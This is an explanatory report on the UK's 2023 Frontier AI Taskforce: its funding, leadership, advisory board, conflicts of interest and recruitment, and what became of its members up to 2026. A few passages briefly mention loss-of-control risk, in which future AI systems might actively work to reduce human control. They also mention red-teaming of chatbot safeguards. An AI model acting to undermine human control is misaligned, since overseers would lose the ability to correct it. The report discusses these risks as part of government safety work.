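# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023: leaders, researchers and partner organisations

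## How the Taskforce was set up and who ran it

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a British government unit that worked during 2023 on the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence. It sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), started with £100 million, and hired AI researchers so that the government could test powerful models itself. Ian Hogarth, an investor, chaired it, and Ollie Ilott, a civil servant, directed it. In November 2023 it became a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

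### The money and the mandate

Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for the unit, then called the Foundation Model Taskforce, on 24 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. A foundation model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a general-purpose AI system trained on very large data sets. In its press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the government said the unit would build up "sovereign" British capability in these models, for public services and the wider economy, and make the models safe and reliable.

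Most of the detail in the April announcement concerned capability. The money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement, and the first pilots in public services would start within six months. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, also called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, so the later turn towards safety had some basis in the first announcement. The government modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Matt Clifford, who chaired the state research agency ARIA, advised on the set-up while the government looked for a chair.

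By 18 June the emphasis had shifted to safety. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research as a key focus for the coming months, ahead of an international summit on AI safety that Britain would host. The summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, gave the Taskforce a deadline for its safety work.

The Taskforce took its new name on 7 September. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can build, so the new name covered far less than the old one. Twelve days later, ministers told Parliament in a written statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the name acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier. The statement still listed British AI capability and public sector uses among the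 Taskforce's tasks.

Hogarth said the Taskforce had not abandoned its first purpose. At a House of Lords committee hearing on 12 September, Baroness Harding asked him whether the unit existed to reduce risks rather than to open up opportunities. He replied that it was "a sequencing challenge", according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). An AI that writes software well can help with cyber attacks, and one that handles biology well can lower the barriers to a biological attack. He wanted to address those dangers first and build up the other areas in parallel.

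When asked about the £100 million budget, Hogarth said the Taskforce had so far spent the money mainly on bringing researchers into government. He described no public service pilots in his answers about the budget, although the first were due six weeks later under the April timetable.

Two other witnesses at the hearing supported the Taskforce but had doubts about its structure and focus. Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said his time at Amazon had shown him that a central group separate from the rest of an organisation absorbs deep expertise quickly but struggles to pass it on to the people who need it. He also asked why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, wanted public money to go to smaller, openly available models as well, arguing that most businesses would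 never need a frontier model. Hogarth defended the Taskforce's approach by saying he had learned from start-ups to focus, because those that try to do everything at once tend to get nothing done.

### What "start-up inside government" meant

The phrase comes from the opening of the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), which Hogarth wrote in the first person and published on the day of the renaming. A background note at the end of the report describes the Taskforce much more soberly, as functionally part of DSIT. Its spending went into the department's ordinary accounts, under the same Treasury controls as the department's other spending. Its appointees were subject to DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy and, on leaving, to the standard rules on jobs former officials may take.

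The Taskforce had two reporting lines. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Accountability for spending ran through a Senior Responsible Officer in DSIT, who oversaw the Taskforce's civil servants and reported to the Permanent Secretary, the department's top official. The Permanent Secretary was also the Accounting Officer, who answers to Parliament for the department's spending. DSIT's ministers were politically accountable.

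So the Taskforce was not legally or financially a start-up. The June press release promised "delegated authority" on the model of the Vaccine Taskforce, but neither it nor the September report set out what the chair could approve alone. The comparison held only in that the Taskforce had a chair from outside the civil service, a narrow objective, and unusually fast hiring for Whitehall. Its line to the Prime Minister probably mattered most. A prime minister's interest can speed up Treasury approval without changing the process, but only while that prime minister is in office.

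### Ian Hogarth

Hogarth trained as an engineer at Cambridge, where in 2005 he built a system that labelled images of breast-cancer biopsies. He went on to co-found Songkick, a music-technology company that changed hands in 2017, and in 2021 the venture capital fund Plural. From 2018 he and another investor, Nathan Benaich, wrote the annual *State of AI* report, a widely read survey of the field. By 2023 he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups. (Tech Monitor, reporting his appointment, credited these investments to Plural, but he had begun making them in 2014, seven years before the fund existed.)

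Before he had the job, Hogarth (2023) set out his views in a long *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. It appeared in April 2023, less than two weeks before the government announced the £100 million. He wrote that the leading AI companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any task that humans can. He called this "God-like AI" because he thought "AGI" failed to convey the enormity of a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it. Nobody had built one, but the computing power used for training had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, and abilities had jumped with it in ways that were hard to predict.

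Work on keeping such systems under control lagged far behind. The 2021 *State of AI* report counted fewer than 100 researchers across the core laboratories working on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Alignment researchers made up 2 per cent of the staff at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Hogarth knew many of the people running the laboratories and thought they would welcome government intervention. Many of them admitted privately that they had found no way to slow down together, and they had financial incentives to keep going.

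He therefore proposed that governments regulate AI under two regimes. Narrowly useful AI could follow the rules for new medicines, with trials before release, while God-like AI needed rules as strict as those for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. As a thought experiment, he described "the Island", a highly secure facility that would be the only place where experts could legally work on God-like AI. Products could leave only once they were provably safe. He cited Cern, the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva, as a precedent.

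The condition of proof would have been hard to meet, because Hogarth himself called alignment "essentially an unsolved research problem". Nothing would have left the Island for the foreseeable future, which makes the scheme close to a ban. He also reported that the research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, a critic of the large AI companies, regarded talk of existential danger as "hype" that attracts capital and distracts from bias and exploitation in systems already in use. Hogarth answered that present and future harms overlap and that governments should tackle both at once.

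The Taskforce that Ian Hogarth chaired was nothing like the "Island" described in his essay. It could not license training runs, restrict chip sales or close laboratories, and it depended on companies' promises for access to their models. It did take up the essay's complaint that private companies were making momentous decisions without oversight. Hogarth described this to the Lords committee as a matter of "state capacity". He said companies had made earnest efforts to test their own systems, but government should not have to rely on them to assess themselves.

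Hogarth was an investor in AI companies and would now lead the testing of such companies. In the essay he had disclosed a small shareholding in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and had said he could no longer invest in companies that contributed to the race, though he would continue to back ones that worked on safety. When he was appointed, he agreed to go further and sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

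The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, last updated in February 2025, lists four holdings directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, and two smaller firms, Conjecture and Lakera. Hogarth sold his shares in all of these except Stability AI, where he made arrangements to receive no personal financial gain. The register gives no details of those arrangements. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that the department considered out of scope. The sales used prices from June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit on those sales from later events that the Taskforce had helped to bring about.

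He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, and to keep what he learned as chair separate from his outside interests.

Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural and chair of the quantum computing company Phasecraft. His other listed directorships included Unitary, Oriole Networks and Proxima Fusion, which designs fusion reactors. At Plural he stepped back from decisions on companies directly within AISI's scope and gave up any direct economic interest in them, except where he counted as a minority passive investor in a collective fund.

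Hogarth also declared other holdings to the Permanent Secretary, who judged them irrelevant to the work. The register does not name these holdings, nor does it mention Helsing, a European company that makes AI for defence and that Hogarth had listed among his personal investments in his essay. If he still held shares in Helsing, they were among the unnamed holdings.

The Lords committee raised the matter in September 2023. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, thought such conflicts were inevitable when government recruits from industry, and asked how DSIT was managing them. Hogarth said that he and Sarah Munby, the Permanent Secretary, had gone through every investment he had ever made. He added that he was doing an unpaid job on top of his day job, and that there was "some definite lunacy" in selling valuable shares to take it. Stowell said that if DSIT had not yet published the steps it had taken,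 she might write to the Technology Secretary to suggest doing so. Hogarth welcomed the scrutiny but saw a reason to wait until the sales were complete before publishing.

Two days before the summit, Byline Times published a harsher critique by the campaigning journalists of The Citizens. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) argued that private interests might unduly influence the unit, and that the attention to frontier risks suited large technology companies with present-day failings to hide. It had little criticism of Hogarth himself, noting his formal duty to deal with conflicts of interest, but questioned what rules applied to other members. In June, Tech Monitor had reported that similar rules would apply to them as they joined, but the September progress report promised only the normal departmental policy. The Citizens asked DSIT what that policy meant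 in practice and got no reply.

The remedy for Hogarth's own shares looks strict, and it cost him money. It is weaker for Plural and the unnamed holdings, where outsiders have to trust the Permanent Secretary's judgement.

### Ollie Ilott

Ilott, by contrast, came from non-technical government jobs. He had worked on the Brexit negotiations and the legislation that followed, then ran the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Just before joining the Taskforce, he was the Prime Minister's Deputy Principal Private Secretary, in charge of the private office for domestic affairs. The Frontier AI Taskforce's report praised him for how well he recruited and shaped teams, and thanked Sunak for letting him leave Downing Street.

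The two jobs hardly overlapped. Hogarth was an unpaid, part-time outsider who set the direction, courted researchers and spoke for the Taskforce in public. Ilott was a career official who led its civil servants, who had to turn Hogarth's plans into contracts, posts and budgets that the department could approve. He also knew from the inside how the Prime Minister's office worked, which must have helped a unit that relied so heavily on that office's support. Hogarth credited him with "General Groves" energy, after the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, though five months earlier Hogarth had used the atomic bomb as a warning about scientists who build something because they can.

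### From Taskforce to AISI

The government launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and Ilott was its first director. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. SC Media UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* reported that the institute would concentrate on risks such as cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. By 2026 it had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

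Ilott left in the autumn of 2025 to become DSIT's interim director general for AI. Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT, and AISI moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

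Beaumont went back to GCHQ that summer. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported in August that Henry de Zoete would be the new director. De Zoete, a technology founder and long-standing government adviser on AI, had played a key part in setting up AISI. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, joined him as chief strategy officer. At the end of November, the two signed the public *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as AISI's directors.

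It is less clear who chairs AISI. Hogarth's last listed term ended on 9 December 2025, but AISI's website still named him as chair in mid-2026. Either record could be out of date. The register has not changed since February 2025, so it would not show a later renewal. The website is also updated slowly, and in late November 2026 its footer still placed AISI in DSIT, four months after that department ceased to exist. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published in September, does not mention a chair. Leung had been AISI's chief technology officer until then.

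In July 2026 Burnham launched a similarly named body, the AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser. It is not a revival of the 2023 unit, and AISI exists separately. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), its remit is to transform public services and unlock growth. This is close to the half of the April 2023 mandate that Hogarth had put second in the sequence. Ilott links the two bodies. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that he would lead the new one as its director general.

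## The advisory board

Hogarth and Ilott could draw on an External Advisory Board, whose first seven members Hogarth named on 7 September 2023. Despite the board's name, four of the seven held government posts. Three were serving national security officials, and the fourth, Matt Clifford, was the Prime Minister's joint representative for the coming summit and chaired a public research agency. The other members were two AI researchers and a family doctor.

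### The seven members

Yoshua Bengio, the board's most famous member, was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for pioneering deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Paul Christiano came from the much smaller field of AI alignment. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and then co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, became one of the Taskforce's first partners.

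The officials on the board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Alex van Someren, a former entrepreneur and venture capital investor who was the government's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security; and Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security. The government first introduced Collins with "IYKYK", short for "if you know, you know", according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. The Frontier AI Taskforce's report now describes his 18 years in the civil service, working on national security, online harms and crime reduction.

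Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP, had chaired both the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Hogarth wanted someone who could speak about the use of AI on the front line, and cited the effect of chatbots on everyday diagnosis. In a statement published by the University of Birmingham, where she was a professor, Stokes-Lampard said she was "relieved" that health and care were part of the thinking.

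Clifford, the vice-chair, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in technology companies and helps people start them. He had advised on setting up the Taskforce that spring. Ministers told the UK Parliament that his job as vice-chair was to unite the Taskforce's work with the preparations for the summit.

### Why AI researchers sat with security officials

Hogarth explained the board's mix of members by saying that a number of the risks from frontier systems touched on national security. Ministers and advisers argued this more fully in November. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to Baroness Stowell's committee, Donelan (2023) wrote that only governments could run evaluations on national security matters, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge and could get a private company into legal trouble.

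Clifford made much the same case to MPs six days later (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, mostly in-house with a few contractors. He called that responsible but limited, because companies do not know about the most extreme cyber and biological threats. He also expected commercial pressure to cut testing short now that OpenAI had serious rivals. Government testers had secrets to protect, so the agreements with the companies provided for what he called "logging-free access", which meant the testers' inputs would not go into future versions of a model.

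This is a good argument for putting people with security clearance on the testing teams, but a weaker one for putting the head of GCHQ on an advisory board. That appointment was probably made because the Taskforce, then a few months old, needed the intelligence agencies to share staff and secrets, which is easier to arrange when their leaders already have a stake in the work.

The membership also indicates which dangers had priority. Security officials know about deliberate misuse by hostile states, criminals and terrorists, and Christiano's field, alignment, deals with the danger that people lose control of an AI system. But the board had a gap in its coverage of misuse. Hogarth's two leading examples of risk were cyber attacks and biological attacks, yet he presented none of the seven members as a specialist in biology or biosecurity, and Stokes-Lampard was there to speak about health care.

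The board's expertise had wider gaps on social questions. It had no lawyer, economist or social scientist, and nobody whose main work was on discrimination, elections or employment. Consumer groups and trade unions had no seat. (The Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce that week to press for laws protecting workers.) Yet the University of Birmingham said in its announcement that the board would also contribute on public sector use of AI and the technology's impact on wider society. When the MPs' committee asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias in an AI system counted as a safety risk, he said it did.

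Seven board members cannot cover every discipline, but Hogarth could fill some gaps through staff and partner organisations. He also called the seven the "initial" members and promised to announce more.

### What the board could do

Ministers told Parliament that the advisory board's members would "guide and shape" the Taskforce's work. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the board would help to guide safety research ahead of the summit. Neither description gave the board a vote or a veto, and DSIT's officials remained responsible for spending.

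The government appears never to have published terms of reference, minutes or meeting dates for the advisory board, so outsiders cannot tell how often its seven members met, or whether they ever met as a group. In October 2023 an MP asked DSIT for the terms of reference of the Taskforce and of the AI Council, an older advisory body that the government had just disbanded. In his reply, which is in Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the DSIT minister Paul Scully said the council's terms had let members serve for up to three years. He gave no terms for the Taskforce, which he called the Foundation Model Taskforce, a name it had dropped seven weeks earlier.

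The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a unit within DSIT, had an advisory board that worked differently. Ministers wound up that board in 2023. Its members included Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who voiced doubts about the Taskforce's structure to the Lords. Another member told the news site The Record that the board had kept minutes and worked transparently. The government had appointed its members through the standard public appointments process, and the same member thought their varied backgrounds and expertise had helped make the board independent. Publishing full minutes would have been awkward for the Taskforce's board, which included the head of GCHQ, but a list of meeting dates and topics would have revealed little.

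Declarations of interest were slow to appear too. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) shows that it first published Clifford's on 10 October 2024, more than a year after he became vice-chair and the same day it answered a freedom of information request for them. The February 2025 version of the department's register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, lists dozens of companies. He held shares in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chaired, and had money in Hogarth's fund, Plural. The chair and vice-chair of the body that tested AI companies therefore had investments in common, though there is nothing improper in that.

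The register gives no conditions for Clifford's seat on the advisory board. The strict conditions it sets out for him, including a ban on new AI investments, apply to a different job that he took in January 2025. No comparable register has been found for Bengio, Christiano or Stokes-Lampard as advisers.

Hogarth had promised more members, but he announced none in his next reports. The official summary of his 30 October 2023 report lists recruits and partners but no new advisers, and his February 2024 report names none either. The board outlasted the Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the board would advise the new institute.

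### Members' influence around the summit

No advice from the board was published, so its influence can be seen only in what individual members did. Bengio and Christiano reviewed *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published in October 2023 to inform the summit. The eight-person review panel drew on a wider range of views than the board. It included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of inflated claims about AI, and John McDermid, a specialist in safety engineering.

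The paper covers more than the board's membership would suggest. As well as cyber attacks, dangerous science and disinformation, it discusses job losses, bias and the concentration of market power. It also describes how people might lose control, either by handing over more and more decisions to systems whose goals differ from theirs or because future systems actively work to reduce human control. It acknowledges that some experts think some of these risks are overstated.

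Tests before release often miss abilities that users later discover, because a better prompt, a new tool or a little extra training can make a finished model more capable at low cost. A Taskforce tester who only asks a model plain questions may therefore underestimate it.

The government did not publish the panel's comments on the paper, so it is unknown how much Bengio or Christiano changed it. Christiano may well have commented on the chapter about loss of control, which is his own subject. But according to the acknowledgements, the panel "only provided comments for consideration" and the paper does not represent its members' views.

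The security services also influenced the government's pre-summit publications. Hogarth (2024) wrote in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that the discussion paper included previously classified information. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) mentions an assessment by the intelligence community. Keast-Butler and Collins may have helped to arrange this, though their agencies could have contributed without having anyone on the board.

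Clifford's influence is much easier to see, but most of it came through his other job, representing the Prime Minister in the summit preparations from August. He told MPs after the summit that the outcome was at the upper end of what his team had hoped for. All 28 countries that attended, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Nine companies also agreed to let governments test their next models before release, which gave the new institute its first big task.

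Clifford also considered it an achievement that Britain had persuaded Bengio to chair an international review of the science. The summit chair's statement, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), promised that the review would be independent. The review followed the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give governments a common account of the evidence.

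### The members since 2023

The review, later renamed the International AI Safety Report, became Bengio's main public role in AI policy. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN took part, and an interim version came out in May 2024. AISI supplied the secretariat, so Bengio chaired an independent report with staff from an institute he also advised. A list of ministerial appointments in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) puts his commitment as chair at 26 days a year, up to 31 March 2026.

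Bengio took on another advisory role at the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, on the expert board of its Alignment Project. The project offers researchers computing power and grants of up to £1 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). In mid-2026 AISI's website still described an advisory board of "national security and machine learning leaders", but Bengio was the only member it named.

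In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the same month that Britain and the United States agreed to have their institutes test models together. He stayed on after the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2026 he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was going back to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director. He estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. As a fallback, ARC is trying to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does and use the explanation to predict when it will misbehave. He gave ARC about a one in ten chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

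A month later the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He remained a senior technical adviser to the US government but agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Evaluating frontier models had been part of that job, so joining the board made him much less useful to the government.

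Keast-Butler was still director of GCHQ on 2 December 2026, when *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow* (Martin, 2026) quoted her on the new post. In May 2024, Collins was still Deputy National Security Adviser and a member of the board. AISI did not name van Someren or Stokes-Lampard when it described the board that month, or on its website two years later.

Clifford's later work for government was mostly about AI's economic promise. In summer 2024 he led the review behind the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and in January 2025 he became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities. He stepped down later that year, although ministers still listed the appointment as current in December. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*.

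Clifford at first intended to keep chairing ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government that this was a "clear conflict of interest", since ARIA puts public money into AI research. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reported that he resigned within days. He agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. Onwurah still wanted to know what checks the government had made.

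The same question applies to AISI, which tests the leading companies' models. DSIT's register still listed Clifford as AISI's vice-chair in February 2025. Jade Leung became vice-chair in the month Clifford joined Anthropic, so he had presumably stepped down by then, but the date is not on the public record. Hogarth had to sell his Anthropic shares to chair the institute, and Clifford, his former deputy, now speaks for Anthropic to governments, including Britain's.

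## The researchers who joined

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants, and by his count only one, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. Rajkumar had three years of experience in the field. He had been a software engineer at San Francisco start-ups and a researcher at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. The Frontier AI Taskforce's September report says that Donelan recruited him and that he paused his PhD to join in April.

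Even Rajkumar was there to advise the Technology Secretary on policy, not to do research. He worked on the plans for the Taskforce, the summit and a public supercomputing programme. Nobody in the department was testing AI models, which was the job the Taskforce had to hire for.

Rajkumar left in August 2024. In his farewell, quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024), he said he had spent two years in the civil service. A start in April 2023 would make it only about 16 months, so he had probably done some work for DSIT's predecessor while still a student. He went back to his Cambridge PhD, which he was completing in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* (2025). He also became a vice-chair for drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a visiting fellow at Oxford.

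### How the Taskforce found people

When he was appointed, Hogarth asked on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers anywhere in the world to contact him through a Google form, and told them he had £100 million to spend on AI safety. By early September hundreds had applied, according to the government announcement that BusinessCloud carried. In October the Taskforce also posted two job adverts on LinkedIn. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, one was for a senior research engineer who knew how to train, adapt and evaluate the latest models, and the other was for a senior software engineer to build the team's tools.

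Personal contacts also helped with recruitment. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth learned that AI researchers he had not known about were urging people in their networks to join. He and Rajkumar did the first hiring together in July. One candidate told them they might get some good people but doubted they would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Hogarth recounted this in his February 2024 report, where he announced that Irving was joining as a research director.

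The first recruits included people from Microsoft and DeepMind, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's September report. Others had worked at AI safety organisations (the Center for Human Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety), so much of the team was probably already worried about extreme risks. The Taskforce would have struggled to hire as quickly without recruiting from AI safety circles, since few people outside them had tried to test a model for dangerous abilities.

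Hogarth said the Taskforce's hardest challenge so far had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. AI companies offered far more money, as well as prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Taskforce's October report. Emran Mian, the DSIT director general responsible for digital technologies, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November that the department had worried about recruitment but was pleasantly surprised by the people it got. He thought many in the industry agreed that companies should not assess their own work.

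The best guide to pay comes from AISI's first job adverts, which appeared just after the Taskforce became the institute. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* found salaries of £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. The department kept to the central pay bands by splitting pay into a base salary and an allowance. The lead for safeguard analysis, for instance, would get a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of between £50,290 and £80,290.

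That pay was generous for Whitehall but modest for the field, where OpenAI had reportedly paid researchers more than $1 million in 2018. By May 2026, staff below senior leadership could earn at most £145,000, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty".

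The phrase fits the contracts. DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) offered 18 to 24 months and DSIT's *UX Engineer* offered 12 to 24 months, and a loan or secondment from another employer was also possible. Civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, which takes time. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AI researchers were used to starting work about a week after applying.

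In 2024 AISI took this problem to the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring and can allow exceptions. The Commission let it appoint a small number of people without open competition, if the posts were of an agreed type and candidates went through several technical and behavioural interviews. It later raised the number. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes AISI's head of alignment, its head of testing and a research engineer, all on 24-month temporary terms. The exception let AISI hire faster, but it meant replacing or reappointing even team leaders every two years.

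In 2023 the Taskforce recruited people on a mixture of terms rather than under that arrangement, and several of its best-known recruits kept their outside jobs.

### The leading recruits

Yarin Gal, the first Research Director, remained an associate professor at Oxford, where he led a machine learning group. He was known for work on Bayesian deep learning, which lets neural networks estimate how uncertain their answers are. *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, an announcement by his Oxford college, Christ Church, notes that *MIT Technology Review* had put him on its 2019 list of European innovators under 35.

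Gal was still a research director in May 2024, alongside Irving and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience. It is unclear whether he still holds the post, but he has kept a link to the institute through his students. MATS's *Xander Davies* shows that Davies, who leads AISI's red team, is doing a PhD at Oxford under Gal.

David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who ran a research group on deep learning and alignment, helped the Taskforce decide what to research before the summit. The government called his role "consultative" and did not give him the title of director. He stayed for six months, then returned to academic work and advocacy.

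Later biographies give Krueger a more senior title. Center for AI Policy's *David Krueger*, for example, describes him as a former research director of the institute. The Taskforce seems to have been casual about titles, and colleagues may well have regarded him as a director. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that he had announced another recruit, Rumman Chowdhury, as a Research Director in October, but his October report had not given her that title either.

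Krueger moved to Canada, where he is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal. In 2025 he received a research chair at Mila, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. He also founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about the risks of AI, according to Common Dreams' *David Krueger*.

Krueger's public statements have become blunt. In *David Krueger on AI*, a 2026 radio interview on Chicago's Morning Answer, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, an insane thing that no one should be doing. On the podcast For Humanity, he said there were less than five years left to change course. He doubts that alignment research will solve the problem and sees AI as a matter of governance and public awareness as much as a technical one. He wants to stop companies from building some AI systems, whereas the Taskforce assumed that companies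 had built these models, or soon would, and evaluated how dangerous they were.

Chowdhury came from a different part of the field, the study of harms AI already causes. She founded Parity, an algorithm auditing company, and then ran Twitter's team on machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rumman Chowdhury*. In 2023 she led a public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON, the largest yet for generative AI. She worked with the Taskforce on societal impacts and on infrastructure for safety research while remaining chief executive of Humane Intelligence, the non-profit she co-founded.

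The arrangement lasted about three months. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that he and Chowdhury had agreed to find other ways to collaborate, in part so that she could continue with her other projects. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, called her departure a notable loss in its *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). The work on societal impacts continued under Summerfield, who arrived the same month to lead it. Chowdhury's website still describes her as head of Humane Intelligence and the US Science Envoy for AI. Commvault's *Rumman Chowdhury* also lists a seat on New York City's AI steering committee.

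Jade Leung joined in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, covering regulation, international agreements and safety procedures for the company's upcoming models. Her PhD was also on AI governance, whereas the researchers around her came from machine learning. She rose faster than any of them and was AISI's chief technology officer by May 2024.

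By May 2026 Leung, the technical head of AISI, which tests AI for danger, was also advising the Prime Minister, then Keir Starmer, on AI, according to The New York Times. Her advisory work extended well beyond safety to the economic benefits of AI. When she gave up both posts in September 2026, for personal reasons, the AI minister credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones across Britain. According to the Cabinet Office, she is now AISI's vice-chair, advises the new AI Taskforce on security and holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

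Nate Burnikell, the Taskforce's Head of Safety, does not appear in either of its 2023 progress reports. He was a career civil servant rather than an AI researcher, and had entered the civil service through an internship for undergraduates from poorer backgrounds. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists work on Covid-19, supply chains and the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees in British homes. The Taskforce had a team of civil servants working beside the researchers, but Burnikell later became deputy director of AISI's research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams. He joined the top leadership as chief strategy officer in August 2026.

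### Counting years of experience

Hogarth judged the Taskforce's hiring by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total was 3 in June 2023, when Rajkumar was the only member. It had reached 50 after 11 weeks and 150 by 30 October, after 18 weeks.

Any team would look large compared with one person with three years of experience. The total also doesn't show how many people were on the team. A total of 150 years could mean 15 researchers with ten years each, who would know the field well but might struggle to test several models at once. It could also mean 50 researchers with three years each, who would have enough people for the work but few to direct it. The October report nevertheless treated the rise from 50 to 150 years as a tripling of the team's capacity.

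This kind of measure also gives more weight to older recruits. Irving had eight years in machine learning, so hiring him would have added more than two people with Rajkumar's experience. Yet in May 2026, when Davies was only 25, he was leading the team that breaks through the safeguards of the most advanced chatbots.

Hogarth did not define a year of frontier AI experience or say whether part-timers such as Gal counted in full. His starting figure covered only full-time employees, but the later totals were for "the team", a vaguer group.

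The first headcount came in February 2024, when Hogarth wrote that AISI had "onboarded 23 technical researchers" and aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. He probably meant 23 in all, rather than 23 new people since the autumn. The team's combined experience rose from 150 to 168 years between November and January. If 23 newcomers had brought those 18 years, they would have averaged less than a year each, or somewhat more if anyone had left, which is hard to believe of a team that boasted about its seniority. In May 2024 AISI used the same verb for "over 30" researchers, and made clear that this was the size of the whole team.

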